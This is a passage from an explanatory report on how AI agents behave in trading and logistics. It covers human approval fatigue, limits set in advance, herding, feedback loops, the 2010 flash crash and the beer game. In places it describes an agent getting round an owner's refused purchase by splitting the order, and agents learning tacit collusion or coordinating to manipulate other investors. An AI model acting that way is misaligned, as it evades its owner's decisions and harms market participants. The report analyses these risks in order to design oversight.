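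### The Citigroup error of May 2022

At Citigroup in London, a person had several chances to stop a mistake that anyone could have recognised from its size. No AI agent was involved. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account of the morning of 2 May 2022. A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of sell orders in 349 stocks, worth $444 billion.

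The trader checked the value in only one field. The price feed for that field had failed, and the software had used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58 million. That looked right to the trader, but other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken 24 minutes. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The blocks stopped orders worth $248 billion. The trader overrode the other warnings without scrolling down.

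A second window then displayed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The problem was hard to spot in the first window's long list, but the trader missed it even when the second window showed a single figure more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

Citigroup's trading software began to sell the shares in small pieces. Automatic controls suspended 242 orders, worth $163 billion, but the software sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, about 24 times what the trader had wanted. Within five minutes, a major index of European shares was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

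Two teams were supposed to monitor the orders. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders, even while it was making calls to find out why the market had fallen. The other, whose system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, sent an email at 09:31. By then the trader had already spotted an unexpected position in a separate risk system, at 09:07, and cancelled the orders at 09:10 after several attempts. The orders had been selling an average of $100 million of shares a minute.

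Both regulators concluded that a hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The London desk introduced a $4 billion limit 11 days after the error. That limit would stop a $444 billion basket but not a $580 million one, which would still be ten times what the trader intended. Catching smaller mistakes still depends on a lower limit that a person can override, or on someone reading the total.

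### Why people approve bad actions

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output instead of checking it. Approval fatigue sets in when people have approved so many requests that they "stop paying close attention to what they're approving" (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). The two are hard to separate in practice, and reviewers can also approve the wrong thing for simpler reasons, such as a screen that leaves out information they need.

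Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much that information matters. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests from AI agents that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests were unsafe. In one, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file built from the full invoices, under an ordinary name. The recipient and the file looked fine, much as an order to sell one put looks fine to a reviewer who doesn't know that the protective put is missing.

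Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
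| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but people took about twice as long and still approved roughly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Arranging the facts differently may or may not have helped. After adjustment, the last of the screens was 7.9 percentage points better than the one before it, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

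At around 33 seconds per decision, the three reviewers from the earlier example could just about handle 300 orders an hour. But they might well be less accurate than the volunteers. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, while a reviewer who sees one bad order in a thousand has much less reason to expect the next order to be bad.

Anthropic ran a larger test in which the dangerous action was rarer. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue may explain the fall, but it can't explain why more than four in five testers who saw the command early didn't refuse it.

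Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused 6 of the 116 it let through, so adding human review after the checker would have raised the total blocked only to 943.

Anthropic sells the product that contains the checker, and the testers worked in someone else's test environment, where a bad command couldn't hurt them. An investor risking their own savings may be more careful. Anthropic also reports that its customers approve 97% of requests and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, though, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of orders if only one in a thousand were bad.

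Changes in the same person's behaviour over time are more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people did not rise in the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

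The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They consider habit the more likely explanation because the reviewers who became most lenient also tended to cut back most on comments. The median time from submission to review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the queue was longer rather than because reviewers read more carefully.

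Software practitioners describe similar pressures in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey. Some had stopped reading what the agent showed them because they were tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount of information. The study warns against taking repeated approvals as a sign of greater trust in the agent.

Some users then turn approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 80, the agent had permission to act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the request for approval didn't make clear what the action would do. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often unattended agents cause damage.

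### When there is no time to ask

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking forum in June 2026 that relying on a person to approve every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). Fast trading strategies support her view, because a price difference that lasts one second will be gone before a reviewer who needs 33 seconds can approve the trade. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue, but each reviewer would still need the same time to read.

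Waiting for approval to sell can let a loss grow, as can wrongly halting a sale. For this reason, stop-loss sales in *AllPath* went ahead without approval even while Zhang was reviewing every change to the strategies.

Others argue that if a trade can't be reversed and happens too fast for anyone to check, that is a reason not to give it to an agent. Often the trade doesn't need to be that fast. An owner who buys $100 of ROAR after its price falls could wait until the evening to approve the order, and a typical day's price move would change its value by about $2, up or down. Even Anthropic, which promotes automatic checking, advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

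This argument is convincing for slow strategies and for large, unusual transactions such as the Aave exchange. It is weaker for trades that limit a loss, because losses that grow during the review can't be reversed either. It also assumes that the reviewer would catch the error. The trader at Citigroup approved the order twice, so a rule requiring human approval would not have stopped it.

### Limits set in advance and approval of exceptions

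One compromise is for people to set limits in advance and review only the actions that fall outside them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common version in which code first blocks actions that are never allowed, then lets low-risk actions through and sends everything else to a person. Developers sort the actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. For a $20,000 account, the code might block any sale of uncovered options, allow share purchases up to $500, and ask the owner about larger ones.

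Using code to choose which orders a person reviews greatly shortens the queue on an ordinary day. If code sends one order in five to a person, 300 orders produce 60 requests, which three reviewers can clear in 40 minutes at two minutes each. The reviewers also have more time for each decision. Anthropic's customers reject 39% of the plans its programming agent presents but only 3% of its requests for single actions. Plans are less frequent and easier to have an opinion about, but they may also be wrong more often.

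Reviewing only the exceptions is difficult because they tend to arrive together. Suppose one rule requires approval whenever a stock has moved more than 3% since the morning. On a day when the whole market falls by 4%, nearly all 300 orders need approval, and the last one again waits more than two hours. Citigroup's controls took a similar middle course, with hard blocks for the largest orders and warnings for the rest, and one mistake set off about two warnings for every order in the basket. The trader also approved a single request for the whole basket, even though one request is easier to review than hundreds of warnings.

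Rules for exceptions also miss bad decisions that look normal. Zhang vetoed two proposals. One would have raised position size limits, and a rule that sends every limit increase to a person would have caught it. The other only added a purchase nearer to the market price, so Zhang would probably not have seen it in advance under that rule.

Some systems let the agent ask for help when its confidence is low. This works only if the agent is unsure when it is wrong. The agent that gave away its entire holding of tokens thought it was sending about $300 worth, so it had no reason to ask.

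An agent may also get round a limit without intending to. If the owner refuses a purchase of 100 shares, the agent may look for another way to reach its goal and place two orders for 50, each small enough to go through without approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends tools that let people specify whether they are refusing one action or everything that leads to the same result. In trading, code can partly enforce the broader refusal by blocking further purchases of the stock.

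A firm also needs to test its reviewers, because fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy allows. The paper suggests recording how long decisions take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. The firm can also plant faulty orders among the real ones and use software to block the planted orders before they reach the market. A reviewer who stops only 10 of 50 planted errors is a weak safeguard, even if they spend a long time on each decision.

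If nobody answers a request for approval, a purchase can usually expire, because the account only misses an opportunity. A sale that limits a loss may have to go ahead anyway, within a maximum size and a minimum price that a person set in advance.

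## When many agents react to the same signal and to one another

A check on one agent's order can't show what other agents are about to do. In the earlier example, each of the ten agents underestimated how far the price would move because none knew that the other nine were buying on the same day.

Agents run by different people can end up acting together in three ways. In herding, they read the same signal and draw the same conclusion. In a feedback loop, one agent's sale lowers the price, and the lower price makes the next agent sell. In learned coordination, agents that never exchange messages learn through repeated trading that they earn more by holding back or moving together.

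A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. Using different AI models can reduce herding, but agents built on ten different models will still sell one after another if their owners have told them all to sell after a 5% fall.

### Many agents, one signal

If 1,000 agents each sell ROAR on one day in ten, an average of 100 sell per day whether or not they herd, so the average can't be used to detect herding. If the agents decide independently, about 100 sell on a typical day, and more than 130 rarely do. If they always make the same decision, all 1,000 sell on one day in ten and none sell on the other nine.

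If each sell order is 0.01% of the day's trading volume, 100 orders make up 1% of the volume and lower the price by about 0.2% under the square-root law. All 1,000 orders make up 10% and lower it by about 0.63%.

Real groups of agents lie somewhere between these extremes. If N agents each sell with probability p, and the decisions of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), the share of agents that sell has a standard deviation of

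√(p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N])

For the 1,000 agents, this standard deviation is just under 1 percentage point if ρ is 0 and 9.5 points if ρ is 0.1. Even a slight tendency to agree makes the swings ten times as large. Adding agents barely reduces them, because only the second term in the brackets shrinks as N grows. With a million agents and a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is still 9.5 points.

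Agents may act alike because they share an AI model, read the same news feed or have the same instructions. Every customer who copies Robinhood's sample instruction has an agent that buys after the same 2% fall. Agents with the same schedule may also trade within minutes of each other, even if they use different models. One of Colin Edsman's agents, for example, checks his positions each day before the close.

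Safeguards can also cause many agents to sell together. A gate that sells everything after a 15% drawdown protects a single account from further losses. If thousands of accounts hold similar shares and use the same threshold, their gates will all sell at about the same time.

Herding isn't always harmful. If ROAR loses its largest customer, its shares are worth less, and agents that all sell at once bring the price to its new level sooner. Herding is more dangerous when the news is false or when the sales set off more sales.

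### How one sale sets off the next

Suppose ROAR trades at $20.00, and every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by 10 cents. Several agents have stop-loss rules set at different prices. Someone then sells 1,000 shares for an unrelated reason.

| Who sells | Shares sold | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The first seller | 1,000 | $19.90 |
| Agents with a stop at $19.90 | 2,000 | $19.70 |
| Agents with a stop at $19.70 | 2,000 | $19.50 |
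| Agents with a stop at $19.50 | 3,000 | $19.20 |
| Agents with a stop at $19.20 | 1,000 | $19.10 |

The loop ends at $19.10 because no agent has a stop there. The first sale alone would have lowered the price by 10 cents, but the price has fallen by 90 cents, or 4.5%. Every agent followed its rule correctly, and nothing about the company has changed.

Buyers can break the loop. At $19.50 the stock is down 2.5%, enough to trigger a purchase by agents with Robinhood's sample instruction. If they buy 3,000 shares while the third group of agents sells 3,000, the price stays at $19.50 and never reaches the last stop. Buying that many shares would take 585 customers spending $100 each. These customers are also herding, since they all act on one signal, but their buying steadies the price.

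A simple formula describes how strong a loop is. If every fall of 1% leads to sales that lower the price by another f%, an initial fall grows in total to

initial fall / (1 − f)

When f is 0.5, an initial fall of 1% grows to 2%. At 0.8 it grows to 5%, and at 0.95 to 20%. If f reaches 1, the fall continues until new buyers arrive or the sellers run out of shares.

The danger can therefore grow faster than the number of agents. If f is proportional to the share of ROAR's stock held by agents with stop-loss rules, and is 0.4 when they hold 20%, an initial fall of 1% becomes 1.67%. When they hold 40%, f is 0.8 and the same initial fall becomes 5%, so doubling the agents' share triples the total fall. These numbers are invented, and f isn't fixed in a real market. It rises when buyers withdraw, because each sale then moves the price further.

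### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented feedback loop happened in the American markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, long before AI agents. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on it that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's account at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

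The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices were already volatile that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

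Selling a fixed share of the volume normally means selling more slowly when few people are trading, but volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute and the algorithm sells 9% of that, or 900. If each of those 900 changes hands five times within the next minute, they add 4,500 contracts to the volume. The algorithm then sells 9% of 14,500, or 1,305, and a minute later 1,487. Its sales level off at about 1,640 a minute, even though no new investors have arrived. If each contract changed hands more than 11 times, the sales would keep growing.

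High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades very fast and rarely holds anything for long, were among the first to buy from the fund. Other traders bought E-minis while selling shares, to profit from the price gap between them, and this spread the selling to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell by about 3%.

The fast traders then bought and resold contracts to one another, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. According to figures from the report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, about 49% of the total. They increased their own holdings by only about 200, or roughly one contract for every 135 traded. An algorithm that measured only volume would have treated this as a busy market with plenty of buyers.

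By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth roughly $57 million. That was less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts and still had 40,000 to sell, worth around $2 billion.

At that moment a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), an education body for the futures industry, the mechanism is meant to keep a falling price from setting off stop-loss orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini soon began to recover. After falling 5.1% in 13 minutes, it rose 6.4% in the next 23.

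The loop continued in individual shares after the pause. Falling prices triggered many small investors' stop-loss orders, which became orders to sell at whatever price was available. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. A share that had cost $40 might sell for $16 or less. Some shares sold for a penny because the only buy orders left were stub quotes, token bids that dealers never expected anyone to accept. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

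CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to enter or change orders. The exchange had an interest in praising its own mechanism, and we can't tell from a single event how prices would have moved without it. But the explanation fits the formula above, because if buyers return during a pause, the next sale moves the price less and f falls.

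### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' report describes a chain of events to which the fund's algorithm, the fast traders and the orders left in the market all contributed. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude, more narrowly, that the fast traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

They argue that when only about 100 contracts remain at the best price and the price is about to move, high-frequency traders are much more likely than ordinary market makers to take them. On a calm day, these trades make the price move a few milliseconds sooner. During the crash, they used up the remaining buy orders sooner, which left slower traders with worse prices and gave market makers a reason to hold fewer contracts.

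The report based its account of what triggered the crash partly on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis, so their work is not an independent check on the report. They also couldn't measure how much the fast traders' behaviour cost market makers, because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data. The exchange's own investigation was more favourable to automated trading than either the report or their analysis, and found that it had helped to steady the market.

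In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house, with fraud and market manipulation. He had used software for spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Shortly before the flash crash of May 2010, his sell orders came to about $200 million, and he replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC considered him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between sell and buy orders.

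Sarao's orders were worth only a twentieth of what the fund was selling. But other traders could see his orders in the book, whereas the fund's algorithm released its orders gradually. So his orders could have scared buyers away without being filled.

These explanations are compatible. One trader can start a fall, another can remove buyers, and a third can spread the selling to other markets. For a developer, it matters more that the fund's algorithm had no price limit and responded to trading volume its own sales had helped create. A language-model agent could follow the same rule today. It might also look for the cause of a sudden fall, find a rumour that seems to explain it, and sell even though its owner had set no stop-loss.

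### Coordination that agents learn without communicating

Unlike herding and feedback loops, learned coordination requires agents to take account of one another, at least indirectly. It is easiest to imagine among reinforcement learners, which are programs that try actions, receive a score for each result and gradually repeat the high-scoring actions more often.

Suppose two such agents learn every morning that ROAR shares, which start the day at $20, will be worth $21 by the evening. Both want to buy, but every 1,000 shares they buy between them raise the price for both by 10 cents.

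| What they buy | Profit of each |
|---|---|
| 2,500 shares each | $1,250 |
| 3,333 shares each | $1,111 |
| 3,750 by one, 2,500 by the other | $1,406 and $938 |

If both agents consider only today's profit, each ends up buying 3,333 shares, since neither can then do better by changing only its own order. Both would earn more if each bought 2,500. But an agent that expects the other to buy 2,500 can make an extra $156 by buying 3,750 instead.

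Repeated trading can remove this temptation. Each agent might buy 2,500 shares as long as the price stays near $20.50, and switch to 3,333 for a few days whenever it goes higher. An agent that orders too much then gains $156 once but loses $139 on each day of the punishment, so two days are enough to make ordering too much unprofitable. The agents need no agreement because each can infer from the price what the other has done.

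They might also settle on small orders for a simpler reason. An agent that happened to try large orders on days when the other was buying heavily would record poor scores and stop trying them. If both become too cautious in this way, they earn the higher profit without any threat of punishment.

In both cases the people who sell to the agents receive $20.50 instead of about $20.67. The price also reflects less of what the agents know. Such restraint is harder to sustain in a busy market, where the price may rise because an outsider has bought. An agent that can't tell an outsider's purchase from its rival's may start punishing its rival for no reason.

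Coordinated agents can also exploit other investors. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) presents research by Wharton finance professors Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou on informed AI speculators that could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

A variation on the ROAR example shows how such a scheme could make money. Two agents buy 2,000 shares between them and push the price from $20.00 to $20.20, paying $20.10 on average. The rise attracts feedback investors, who buy 6,000 shares and push the price to $20.80. The agents then sell at an average of $20.70 and make $1,200. Without the feedback investors, they would have sold at the average price they paid and lost the bid-ask spread.

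The first purchase has no value until others follow, so it makes sense only to an agent that plans at least one step ahead. Coordination also helps, because an agent that sells early cuts the price rise short for its partner. The scheme combines two of the mechanisms, because learned coordination starts a feedback loop that other investors then keep going.

Unlike reinforcement learners, most language-model agents don't change their model after each trade, so they are unlikely to discover such a strategy through thousands of small adjustments. But their training data includes writing about trading, and they may be able to reason their way to the strategy. They can also keep notes on how a rival responded last time. Evidence about one kind of agent is therefore a poor guide to how often the other would coordinate.

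Agents with small accounts are unlikely to use either scheme. An agent with $1,000 can hardly move a price, so it gains nothing by holding back. The concern applies mainly to large firms whose agents compete with the same few rivals in the same market every day.

### Whether a variety of models would help

AI agents could also make trading more varied. One agent might read the accounts of small companies that few people follow, while another tracks shipping data and a third manages money for someone who needs it in March. If these agents replace investors who would all have followed the same tip on social media, herding will decrease. Whether agents increase herding therefore depends on what the same people would do without them.

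The formula for herding shows how much a mix of AI models could reduce it. Suppose again that each agent sells on one day in ten, and that the correlation between two agents' decisions is 0.4 if they use the same model and 0.1 if they use different ones.

| How a large group of agents divides among models | Typical swing in the share that sells |
|---|---|
| All use one model | 19.0 percentage points |
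| 85% use one model, 5% each of three others | 16.9 |
| A quarter use each of four models | 12.5 |
| Each uses a different model | 9.5 |

Four equally popular models reduce the swing by about a third. Each additional model helps less, and even a separate model for every agent only halves the original swing, because different models still respond alike to some extent. Variety also helps little if most customers choose the same model. A regulator would therefore need to know how many models are on offer and how many agents use each one.

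The evidence on whether models agree is mixed. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as described earlier. If their trading decisions were as correlated as the forecast errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a group of agents would swing about twice as widely as a group of people.

But identical forecasts can lead to different trades. Two agents may both expect ROAR to fall when only one of them has any to sell. Differences in holdings, instructions and timing, which a forecasting test doesn't measure, reduce the correlation between trades.

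The Bank of England is looking for better evidence, and its tests will focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (April 2026). Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, described experiments with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. One of them, Project Logos, observes language-model agents in a simulated market to find out which design features lead to herding. That knowledge would be more useful to developers than a general warning.

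Variety protects less against feedback loops. The agents with stops at $19.90 and $19.70 in the ROAR example could use entirely different models and still sell in the same order. A wide spread of stop levels would help, as would enough agents willing to buy while the others are selling.

### What central banks expect and what has happened

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned about trading agents for several years. In 2024 he spoke about "deep trading agents", neural networks trained on large amounts of data that can produce orders directly. According to FIN's summary, he saw two main risks. The agents could make the market brittle and highly correlated, and their incentives could conflict with the public good.

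In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, but he named herding as a risk that might develop (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

He returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a speech of 11 November 2026. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) summarises the argument as a warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ability to buy or sell without moving the price much. Liquidity mattered in the flash crash, when selling did the most damage once buy orders had almost disappeared. Agents that stop offering to buy can therefore be as dangerous as agents that sell.

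In its November assessment of financial stability, the committee examined what might happen when multiple agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expressed similar concerns on 16 November. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that he named herd-like trading and market manipulation by self-learning algorithms as possible dangers. He added that agents acting for bank customers could speed up a bank run, since they can move deposits as soon as they see a worrying report. A run is also a feedback loop, because each withdrawal gives the remaining customers a stronger reason to leave.

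In the Federal Reserve's latest survey, 87% of contacts cited AI as a salient risk to the financial system. This is weak support for concerns about trading agents, because the worries CNA reports from the survey are cyberattacks, complex financing and disappointing profits at AI companies.

These warnings are about what agents could do, and neither Breeden nor Barr pointed to a market fall that agents had caused. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she thought this could change quickly.

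Major share indices fell by around 4% to 6% over three months in the autumn, and the Bank attributed this to concern about the prospects of AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. That explanation doesn't involve trading agents either, and the decline was much slower than a flash crash, which is over within the hour.

Agents could still have contributed unnoticed. The records Kirilenko and colleagues used identify the account behind each trade, but an account number alone doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent made the decision.

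Small investors' agents are unlikely to have contributed much so far, because they trade too little. Agents at Robinhood took about six months to make roughly $1.6 billion in trades, whereas in 2010 the mutual fund's algorithm sold $1.9 billion of contracts in 13 minutes. Agents could far more easily move the price of a stock that trades only a few million dollars a day, and one of Robinhood's sample instructions tells them to look for little-known companies.

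## Routing and dispatch: failures in vehicles, flights and supply chains

Dispatch software can send too many lorries down one road, just as trading agents can all buy the same stock. The extra buyers pay a higher price, but the extra lorries have to wait. If a warehouse has no free loading bay, the next lorry can't unload, even if its operator is willing to pay more.

### How software computes and revises a route

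Routing software treats a map as junctions joined by stretches of road, each with an expected driving time. It keeps a list of the shortest time found so far from the depot to each junction. Suppose the direct road to junction B takes 15 minutes, while junction A is 10 minutes from the depot and 3 minutes from B. The software replaces the 15 with 13 and records that the route goes through A. It always continues from the nearest junction it hasn't yet processed, so it finds the quickest route without trying every route.

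When a new load comes in, the software looks for the lorry that can collect it with the smallest detour. If a lorry is at point i, its next stop is j and the new load is at n, the detour is

t(i, n) + t(n, j) − t(i, j)

where t is the driving time between two points. One lorry is 40 minutes from its next stop and 25 minutes from the load, and the load is 30 minutes from that stop. Its detour is 25 + 30 − 40 = 15 minutes. A second lorry is only 10 minutes from the load but is driving the other way, and its detour is 10 + 30 − 20 = 20 minutes. The first lorry gets the load, unless the extra 15 minutes would make it late for another customer.

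The software repeats these calculations when traffic changes or a driver falls behind. It shouldn't act on every improvement, because a plan that saves two minutes now may be slower by the next update, and drivers can't follow a route that keeps changing. Developers can require a minimum saving of, say, ten minutes before the software changes a plan. They can also have it keep each lorry's next stop fixed and change only the later ones.

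### What agents add, and what they do without approval

Dispatchers do much of their work by message and phone, and language-model agents can take over some of it. For example, a shipper may let its agent pay up to $850 to move a load. A haulier asks for $900, the agent offers $800, and they settle on $840. Other agents can rebook passengers after an airline cancels a flight, or reorder stock when a shop runs low.

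Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, name one such product already on the market, from the company Pactum, which automates negotiations with large numbers of suppliers for firms such as Walmart. A firm that automates a negotiation can let the agent accept any terms within a set range, or have a buyer approve each deal at the end. Trumpler and colleagues make a related distinction between authority, which is the decisions an agent is allowed to make, and autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. An agent that is allowed to reorder stock but asks a manager every time has little autonomy despite having plenty of authority.

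The cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drive without anyone approving each manoeuvre and ask a remote assistant for help in certain situations. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). That is about 340 miles of driving for every hour an assistant works, so the assistants can't be approving ordinary turns and lane changes.

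In the same month, Senator Markey's office asked seven American operators, including the driverless lorry developer Aurora, how often people intervene and how long the connection between vehicle and remote assistant takes. The office argues in its report that a vehicle with nobody on board needs much stricter rules for its remote staff than one with a safety driver.

### How routing errors differ from trading errors

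Agents rebooking passengers compete for a fixed number of seats, whereas an agent that buys too many shares still gets them, but at a higher price. Suppose an airline cancels a flight with 180 passengers, and the next flight has 40 free seats. All 180 passengers' agents may see a free seat in the same second, but only 40 can book one. The other 140 have to search again, and may all try the next flight on the list at once.

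Mistakes also take longer to undo than in trading. In an earlier example, the investor who bought 190 shares too many could sell them the next day at a cost of $3.80 in spread. A lorry that has driven 40 minutes in the wrong direction needs about another 40 to get back, and by then the driver may not have enough legal driving hours left to make the delivery.

The biggest difference between routing and trading agents is what happens when they stop. A trading agent that stops sending orders may leave its owner with a losing position, but a driverless car that stops at a junction can block an ambulance. Aircraft can't stop in flight, so an air traffic system has to keep guiding them even after its software fails.

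### Two roads and old traffic data

Suppose 20 vehicles a minute reach a fork where two equally long roads lead to the same town. Just after the fork, each road crosses a bridge that can carry 12 vehicles a minute. If the vehicles split evenly, 10 a minute cross each bridge and nobody waits. But the dispatch software sends every vehicle to the road that was faster a minute ago.

| Minute | Sent to road A | Sent to road B | Queue on A at the end | Queue on B at the end |
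|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |

One road always has a queue, although the bridges together can carry 20% more vehicles than arrive. When new data arrive every minute, the longest wait is only 40 seconds. When they arrive every ten minutes, the software sends 200 vehicles to one road before it switches. The queue grows to 80 vehicles, and the last one waits 6 minutes and 40 seconds while the other bridge is empty. The same then happens on the other road.

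Routing software can react too late even when its data is fresh. If the bridges are ten minutes' drive from the fork, no queue can form until the first vehicles get there. By the time the software detects the queue, after 11 minutes, 220 vehicles have taken the road to that bridge and 200 of them have yet to reach it. The queue keeps growing for another ten minutes, to 88 vehicles, even though the software is now sending everyone the other way.

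Choosing each vehicle's road by coin toss would work better. More than 12 vehicles would then take the same road in only about one minute in four, and the resulting queue would usually be short. Better still, the software could count the vehicles it has already sent and include them in its forecast for each road, but this works only for vehicles it controls. If two firms each send ten vehicles a minute and both follow the latest traffic data, they produce the same queues as in the table, even though neither sends more than one bridge can carry.

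### AI agents in the beer game

Delays have a similar effect on orders for stock, and business schools have taught this since the 1960s with a simulation called the beer game. The players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the player running the factory decides how much beer to brew, and the others decide how much to order from the next company up the chain. Deliveries typically take two weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. They pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill, and try to keep the chain's total cost low.

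Suppose the retailer sells 4 crates of beer a week and keeps three weeks' sales, or 12 crates, in stock. When sales rise to 8, it needs 24 in stock, so it orders 20 crates, 8 to replace what it sold and 12 to build up the stock. The wholesaler, which is used to orders of 4, applies the same rule and orders 20 + 3 × (20 − 4) = 68. The distributor orders 260, and the factory plans to brew 1,028. Each increase over the usual 4 crates is four times the one before. A week later the retailer sells 8 again and orders only 8, so the companies above it end up with far too much beer. Economists call this growth in orders the bullwhip effect.

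In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play all four roles. They ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model, with the same customer demand and instructions each time. The last column gives the standard deviation of the cost as a share of the average.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Variation between games |
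|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after specialised training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The researchers compared the models with teams of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in all. Without extra help, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students' and Qwen's were 77% lower. With a budget limit and better information, the best set-up cut costs by as much as 80%. These percentages are approximate, because the 33% figure implies a student average of about 5,900 and the 77% figure implies about 6,900. Either way, GPT-5 mini's worst game cost considerably more than the students' average, so a company that chose this model for its low average cost could still have a very expensive quarter.

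Even small inconsistencies can grow on their way up the chain. If the retailer's agent orders 20 crates in one game and 21 in another, the stock rule above makes the wholesaler's orders differ by 4, the distributor's by 16 and the factory's by 64. Long and colleagues call this growth "agent bullwhip". They measure it by dividing the variance of a company's order across games by the variance of the order from the company below it:

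Ψ = variance of this company's order / variance of its customer's order

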